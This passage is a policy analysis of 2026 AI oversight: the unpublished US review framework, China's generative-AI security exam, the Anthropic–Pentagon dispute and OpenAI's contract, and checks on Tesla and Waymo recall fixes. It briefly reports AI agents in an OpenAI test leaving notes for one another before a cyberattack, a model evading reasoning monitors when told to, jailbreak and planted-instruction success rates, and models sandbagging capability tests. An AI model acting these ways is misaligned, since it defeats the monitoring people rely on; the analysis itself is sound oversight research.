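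The government obtained the restricted release, which was a real safeguard for the same reason as the limited return of Mythos 5. But neither side seems to have explained why a broad launch was acceptable on 8 July but not on 26 June. Evaluators may have found and fixed something serious, or officials may just have wanted more time. OpenAI said it would use the preview partly to reduce unnecessary blocks, so some of its filters may have loosened over those two weeks.

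Restricting customers also did nothing about the danger inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's security researchers traced July's attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

### The framework that officials finished and kept

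The White House completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The order requires the tests of cyber ability to be secret, but not the framework. An official told Axios that unclassified material is not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

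People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* gave this account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms.
- The review excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- The government stores a submitted model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Employees have limited access during the review.
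- Officials from several agencies take part, and they want models as close to release as possible.

Excluding open models is hard to justify by risk alone. A company can tighten the filter on a closed model after launch, but it can't recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can often train the safeguards out. Review before release therefore seems more valuable for an open model of equal ability. The administration might answer that the most capable American models are closed, and that a voluntary US framework wouldn't constrain Chinese developers. Those replies would be stronger if the framework covered any open model that passed the NSA's threshold.

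The limit on employees' access could be more useful. Nolan took it to mean that a company's own staff would have to restrict their use of a model during the review, though the reported wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would address a risk that most launch rules miss, but a 30-day restriction just before launch would come too late for tests like the one OpenAI was running in May.

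The best-documented use of the review so far is for GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the process productive. He stressed that the review was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it."

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with considerably more protection than GPT-5.6 had. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation during development, encryption of saved copies of the model, stronger resistance to jailbreaks, and monitoring of every outside use in which the model operates tools. It does not credit any of these to the government. The Hugging Face attack is at least as likely as the government to have caused the stricter isolation. OpenAI also says in *Path to Astra* that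 it has strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February, which was four months before the order.

OpenAI reported one change for the worse, which is that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A test of hacking ability might not reveal this. Outsiders know about it because OpenAI published it, but they cannot find out whether the government's reviewers considered it.

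*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The order does not require officials to announce which models they have reviewed, how long the reviews took or what changes they asked companies to make, so the public record since October shows little about how they are using the framework.

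### Is a voluntary review a licence in practice?

Critics from left and right argue that the review amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. The administration disclaimed any power to license models, but ten days later used export controls to take Anthropic's off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a restricted launch it hadn't wanted, and waited for approval before widening it. Its CEO, Sam Altman, had publicly called the request "bad news". On this view, a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product can't freely decline a review.

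Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reached the same conclusion from the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the order an involuntary licensing regime and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. Ball later joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a stake in the question. The argument has also appeared on the legal site Lawfare, but Adam Conner wrote both that piece and the Center for American Progress article.

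The administration bases its answer on the text of the order. No law requires developers to submit models, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the policy as a way to protect infrastructure and keep America's lead in AI. Just Security agrees that the order could not have created a lawful licence, because it cites no statute that would allow one.

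Both sides can be right, because one is talking about legal duties and the other about what companies expect to happen. The sequence of events supports the critics. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and released its model without suffering for it, which would be the best evidence. But a company might also cooperate because it wants help with security, or wants officials to share the blame if something goes wrong.

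If this is licensing, it lacks the features that make a licence useful for safety. A licensing authority normally states what an applicant must show, decides by a deadline, gives reasons and allows an appeal. Without published requirements, a company may work on the safeguards it thinks officials will like, or on staying on good terms with those officials. The center also warns that a president could give early access to one political party and not the other. Nobody has reported such an abuse, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

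The quality of the reviewers also matters. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Ball as saying in late June that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards before Fable 5 returned. These accounts can both be true if the researchers resumed work late in the dispute, but that would mean the government made its most drastic decision without its main testing body.

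### China's published exam

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots. The company sends its assessment to the provincial office, which tests the service and passes the case to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

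In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, which explains how to carry out the assessment. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the main tests. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is also formally voluntary. But regulators use it to judge filings, so a company that wants to launch has little reason to ignore it.

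The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes subverting state power and damaging the country's image, along with terrorism, violence and obscenity. The company writes banks of questions about these risks and tests its model on a random sample of them.

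| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and check samples of its training data. The limit on wrongly refused questions is sensible, because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Nobody has reported a similar limit in the American framework, although false positives were central to the argument over Fable 5.

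Such precise rules affect what companies build, because a developer has to assemble the keyword list and the question banks whether or not it thinks them useful. The rules also leave the test open to Goodhart's law, since a company can improve its score without making its model much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 80% of dangerous questions. The company trains it on the 500 questions in its bank until it refuses 99% of them, but its refusal rate on unfamiliar questions rises only to 82%.

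| | Refused, out of 300 | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the company's bank | 297 | 285 | Pass |
| Questions the model has never seen | 246 | 285 | Fail |

Chinese officials seem to understand this problem, because they also ask questions of their own and keep part of the test secret. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, *Financial Times*, 2024) describes a company that failed its first attempt without getting a clear reason. Its staff asked other companies for advice, made some guesses and passed months later. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that specialist agencies had begun to coach companies for the test.

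### How models that face the exam behave elsewhere

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. TC260-003 mentioned those dangers, along with models that deceive people or copy themselves, as matters for developers to watch, but set no test for them. If companies build safeguards mainly to pass the test, Chinese models should have strong safeguards on politics and weaker ones against these untested risks.

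The evidence partly supports this. In CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. When the models worked as agents, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where it would encounter them.

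However, CAISI had downloaded DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own computers, while the Chinese filing covers a complete service, including the filters around the model. DeepSeek's own paper on R1 in *Nature* (2025) rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better with the company's filters. CAISI's test is the right one for judging the danger of releasing the weights, but it doesn't show that the chatbot covered by the filing is equally easy to misuse. CAISI is also part of a government that wants customers to choose American models, although the test's method and figures are specific enough for others to check.

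Some of the gap between Chinese and American models may also reflect how much developers of open models spend on safety training, regardless of any government test. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers at the technology company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts with an automated jailbreak. All of them worked on DeepSeek R1, but 96% also worked on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta that didn't have to pass a Chinese government test. On OpenAI's o1-preview, 26% worked.

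Differences between languages are better evidence that companies fit their safeguards to the government's test. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. This pattern would make sense if Moonshot had concentrated on a test in Chinese. But the model also learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered, which could produce the same pattern without any deliberate effort by the company.

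Political restrictions may also make a model's code less secure. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of baseline tests. When the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suspected that training on political topics had accidentally affected the model's other behaviour, though it could not prove this.

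None of this research compares the same company's model with and without the exam. The research does show that a model from a company that faces the exam can be easy to misuse in areas the exam leaves out. It is an inference that the exam caused this by drawing effort away from other safeguards, because without the exam those companies might have put that effort into making their models more capable.

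### Who is the secret kept from?

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of the test** | Public: cyber ability | Public: 31 risks |
| **Threshold or pass mark** | Classified, but officials may share it with developers | Published |
| **Questions** | Classified | Written by the company, with unpublished ones from officials |
| **Results** | Not published | List of approved services, without scores |

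Secrecy makes a test harder to game only if the company being tested doesn't know the answers. American officials may tell developers the results of the classified assessments "as appropriate", and the three leading developers commented on the framework before anyone else saw it. The test questions may well remain hidden from developers, which would preserve much of the benefit of secrecy. But the public knows the least about the tests, even though it can't game them because it has no model to train.

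No published study shows that the American test has been harder to game. The claim that it has rests on general reasoning about tests and on cases like ChatGPT Agent, in which expert evaluators found unexpected flaws. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if its criteria are too narrow or it is too short, and that federal systems holding sensitive model data would attract attackers. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from correcting a badly designed test.

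There is good evidence that leading firms had better access. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that officials briefed only a handful of companies in August, and that others might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish the framework. Soon after the order, the law firm A&O Shearman had advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves as trusted partners.

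Whether this access has helped them commercially is less certain. Nolan found that smaller developers worried customers would prefer government-reviewed models, but others thought open developers might gain from having fewer obstacles. Nobody has yet shown that a company lost sales because officials left it out. A published standard can also favour large firms, since start-ups have to pay for the same question banks and keyword lists.

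Governments can publish some parts of a test and keep others secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares AI review with export controls. The US has long published the technical thresholds for those controls, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that officials publish what makes a model subject to review, a maximum length for the review, and yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and with what result. Companies would then know when to expect a test but not what it would contain.

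Companies could still game the threshold. Some laws and bills have based theirs on the amount of computation used to train a model, often 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy notes that a developer can structure its training to stay below such a threshold, or improve a model afterwards with too little computation to cross it. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but a company could train its model to do badly on the capability test. Officials would therefore also need to test some models that developers say fall below the threshold.

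## What happens when a government wants safeguards removed?

In 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on what the military could do with its models. Anthropic refused, and the department barred it from military supply chains. The officials who restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 later that year, in June, instead wanted stronger protection against misuse.

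### A contract with two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets on its own.

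The two limits existed only in the contract, so dropping them would not have changed the software. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used its models, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The military version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not block anything.

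In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department.

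Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers who might sabotage or subvert its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

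The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It kept Anthropic out of military systems but did not stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

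The department's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the government uses AI, because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, while Anthropic is unelected. On this view, Anthropic should have no more say over how the military uses its AI than a truck company has over where the army drives its trucks.

The department also worried that a commander might not have time to wait for someone to interpret a contract's limits. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply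 Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the incident made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan properly if a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. He had also filed a brief supporting the department.

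Anthropic sees its limit on weapons as a safety limit set by what current models can do. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said the Department of War had not taken up Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

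Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for the whole population at once.

The argument about reliability is stronger, because a developer has seen its model fail in ways a general has not. The argument about surveillance is mostly a claim that the law is inadequate, and the department can fairly reply that Congress should fix it. But a company doesn't need to win that argument to decline to sell something. Anthropic's weakest point is the telephone call, because it said in March that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and a company that approves exceptions during an operation would be doing that.

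None of this explains why the department needed more than a different supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
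| **What they might do** | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| **Ruling** | Set aside the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the exclusion by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. In August she ruled that section 3252 covers secret sabotage, not openly insisting on contract terms. The department had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but dropped the claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors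 from all business with Anthropic.

The department's remaining justification was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She thought the government's behaviour showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger, and Michael was still trying to close a deal afterwards.

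In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users from completing some tasks. In the one incident Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the public version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

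Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company could not alter a model already in use, but it could change the next one, which the military would eventually need. Lin's answer to that worry was that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. The majority's concern would still be reasonable if those tests could miss a restriction trained into the model, but the same concern would then apply to every AI supplier.

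Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor who honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

Neither ruling settled whether Claude can safely run a weapon, which was the factual question at the centre of the dispute.

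On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, although Anthropic has won its challenge to the other designation.

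### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but announced three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract, so readers can compare the promises with that wording.

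OpenAI's weapons clause adds very little to existing rules. It bars the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". If no rule requires human control, the clause doesn't restrict that use. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way. Anthropic's limit would have applied even where autonomous weapons were legal.

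OpenAI says the contract also protects against later changes because it refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The quoted text gives the date of one directive on testing autonomous weapons. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the department could argue that a looser policy would loosen the clause too.

The first version of the surveillance terms also relied on existing law. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but many intrusive forms of monitoring have some constraint. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the department added stronger wording on 2 March. The department now accepts that the contract prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This adds protection if it covers purchases that are currently legal, the gap Amodei had described.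 However, the new text begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what the law already bans.

OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" this, but the new contract language it quoted does not include the exclusion. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's messages that week had raised further questions about how far it would go along with the government.

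OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs the model on remote servers rather than on devices such as drones. It also keeps control of the classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers work with the department. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model on a remote server could still choose targets for a weapon that has a connection.

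| Safeguard | Does it forbid anything the law allows? | Can it limit what the system does? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Yes | No, contract only |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Yes | No, contract only |
| OpenAI: human control of weapons where rules require it | No | No, contract only |
| OpenAI: no deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with bought data | Probably, but the wording is disputable | No, contract only |
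| OpenAI: remote servers only | Yes | Yes, for weapons without a connection |
| OpenAI: classifiers it runs itself | Possibly, if they block lawful requests | Yes, if they recognise a forbidden use |

Anthropic had stricter promises, but OpenAI is better able to notice a breach. If classifiers reliably detected mass surveillance, OpenAI's arrangement could protect people better than a contract whose author cannot see what the customer is doing. No outsider has tested this. Surveillance is also hard to recognise one request at a time, because a request to match two lists of names may look the same whether the names belong to foreign spies or American protesters.

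OpenAI and Anthropic have criticised each other's safeguards, though each had an obvious interest in thinking the other's were weaker. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff, and apologised for the memo after it leaked.

The published terms do not name an independent party to judge whether a breach has occurred. Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from someone else. OpenAI can look for breaches itself and says it could end the contract over one, but a company deciding whether to do that would now have to consider what happened to Anthropic. It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's classifiers block a lawful use, because the contract promises the department all lawful uses while OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards.

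OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using the system, whereas Anthropic could not change a model once it was installed. The risk of interference alone therefore does not easily explain why the department treated the two companies differently. The department may simply trust a supplier that accepted its wording.

OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Hegseth's January order applies to all of them, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His remark suggests that those vendors accepted the general clause, but it doesn't show which technical controls they kept.

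### A regulator that wants less

Responsive regulation assumes that the state wants more safety than the firm does, but in this case the department used much the same methods to get fewer limits. Officials spent months on persuasion, set a deadline, and then went almost straight to the top of the enforcement pyramid. They skipped the obvious middle step of ending the contract and buying from someone else, which Lin said the department was free to do.

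The department would reject this description and say it wanted to protect American troops, who could die if a model refused an order during a battle. That danger is real, and any estimate of a safeguard's effect on expected harm has to include it. But the theory covers how a regulator should respond to a firm that resists, and is much less useful for deciding what to do if the firm is right about the risk.

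It also matters which officials a company deals with. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 because it thought the safeguards were too weak. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban in court, news reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. One part of the government can therefore punish a company for having too many restrictions while another punishes it for having too few.

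Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party when a regulator has the wrong aims. These two limits most affect Americans whose data the government might buy and civilians near a battlefield, but neither group took part in the negotiations. Outside groups filed fifteen briefs in the Washington case, but only after the department had acted. Congress is probably the best body to set such limits. A law on autonomous weapons or bought data would address the department's complaint about unelected companies and bind every supplier equally.

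### What keeping a safeguard cost

Before the deadline, a senior official told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", as quoted by Scientific American. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this forecast. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, but the measures had been in force for less than a month when Lin blocked them.

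The wider penalty changes a company's calculation much more than the loss of a contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes $100 million from a military contract and values a safeguard at $300 million, counting its reputation and the loyalty of its staff. If refusing to drop the safeguard costs only the contract, the company will refuse. A 20% chance of a blacklisting that would cost $2 billion in other business raises the expected cost of refusing to $500 million, so the company gives in, as it would at any chance above 10%.

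Some changes in other firms' behaviour are documented. Military contractors began to reassess their use of Claude, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days, although public criticism of its deal explains the change at least as well as Anthropic's example does. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

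The designation's effect on other developers' safeguards is still unknown. Trade associations supporting Anthropic's case told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work on AI, who also supported the case, warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. No AI developer is publicly known to have dropped a safeguard because of the designation. OpenAI accepted the department's general clause after Hegseth had threatened the designation but before it was formally made, and OpenAI might have accepted the clause without the threat.

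The lesson for other companies also depends on which court was right about the motive. If Lin was right, Anthropic's mistake was to argue in public, and a cautious company would refuse quietly or not publish its limits, so outsiders would know less about which safeguards exist. The government also claimed that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Lin inferred from this that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms at the deadline, and a company that expects the same treatment has little reason to accept.

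If the D.C. Circuit's majority was right, the penalty was for the refusal itself, and keeping quiet would not have helped. Moving a limit from the contract into the software would not have helped either, because the majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk. Under that ruling, a company that replaced a contractual promise with a working filter could be easier to exclude.

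## Did fixes made to lift bans or close investigations work afterwards?

In a few cases, regulators or journalists checked how an AI safeguard was working after a company had introduced it under official pressure. The best documented cases involve cars, where a failure can leave wreckage or video footage. There is less evidence on chatbots.

### Tesla's driver warnings

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles. Its investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and set about half aside, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467 fell into three types, according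 to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024):

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, usually on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident while the car kept up its speed.

Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes of the first type. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all, although they had been meeting Tesla's requirements for paying attention. Drivers could therefore satisfy Tesla's existing safeguard without watching the road.

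NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but manufacturers usually file one themselves first. A recall obliges the company to offer a free remedy, which for Tesla meant sending new software to the cars over the internet. Officials began taking Tesla through their findings in October 2023, and on 12 December the company recalled about two million cars. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add more warnings. A letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists five changes:

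1. Drivers could choose to turn Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two. In this mode, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the speed control, so the car slows down noticeably.
2. Autopilot demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads.
3. It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned it on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
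5. On two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the cars, according to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). On the same day, it opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were of the first type, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental override.

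The agency had other reasons for doubt. When its testers covered the driver-monitoring camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Cars already on the road received the one-pull setting switched off, so owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again while driving. Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring in the third change. It had also released separate updates to reduce skids on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes, and in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis to show the remedy would improve safety.

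The 20 crashes are weaker evidence of failure than they look, because the crash rate appears to have fallen by about three quarters after the recall. In the year or so to August 2023, the agency counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes occurred in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. The agency's opening document listed no injuries in any of them.

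But the two counts are hardly comparable. The later one was preliminary and covered only cars with the new software, which many owners had not yet installed. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash, because it mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device goes off. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that could have shown whether the new software worked: the weekly miles driven on Autopilot by cars with and without it, how many warnings the cars had displayed, and how many drivers were using the optional setting. Analysts could then compare crashes per million miles with and without the software. That comparison could still mislead, because owners who install an update promptly may also be more careful drivers.

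No readily available public record shows whether or how the inquiry ended. Tesla's public progress reports show that it had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, by the end of 2025 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). This figure does not measure whether the new warnings affected drivers.

### A Tesla fix that seems to have worked

The evidence is clearer in another Tesla case. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Teslas were braking for no reason on open roads. Tesla had released a software update for the problem early that year. The agency had 300 reports when it started. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (*美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查*, 2026).

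NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing the low hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The braking had not pushed cars out of their lanes or brought the vehicle behind close enough to cause a crash. Some owners may have tired of complaining, so the problem probably shrank less than the number of reports did. Still, the agency waited until it had several years of falling numbers, and it considered both the number of incidents and how dangerous each one was. But four years is a long time to wait for an answer, and would be much too long if the harm were severe.

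### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, so that children can cross the road safely. In September 2025, someone filmed a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, going around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Schools in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents, including one in which the car drove on while a pupil was still in the road.

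The order of events matters here, because Waymo's vehicles kept passing buses after the company had announced its fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary investigation |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo writes to Austin's schools to reassure them about its software updates |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating every affected vehicle |
| 1 December 2025 | Austin's schools record another violation |
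| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus while children are boarding |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

A lawyer for the Austin schools complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's reassuring letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have happened before Waymo finished updating its software, but the violation on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, happened afterwards. The updated software had already been on the road for three weeks when Waymo filed a recall offering it as the remedy, and at least one vehicle running it had reportedly passed a school bus illegally.

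Waymo said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses, and that nobody had been hurt, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The schools had asked for a cruder safeguard, which was to keep the cars off the road while children travel to and from school, but Waymo did not pause its service, School Bus Fleet reported. A ban during those hours would have cost Waymo fares, but it would have kept its cars from passing school buses at those times, and anyone at a bus stop could have checked whether the company was complying.

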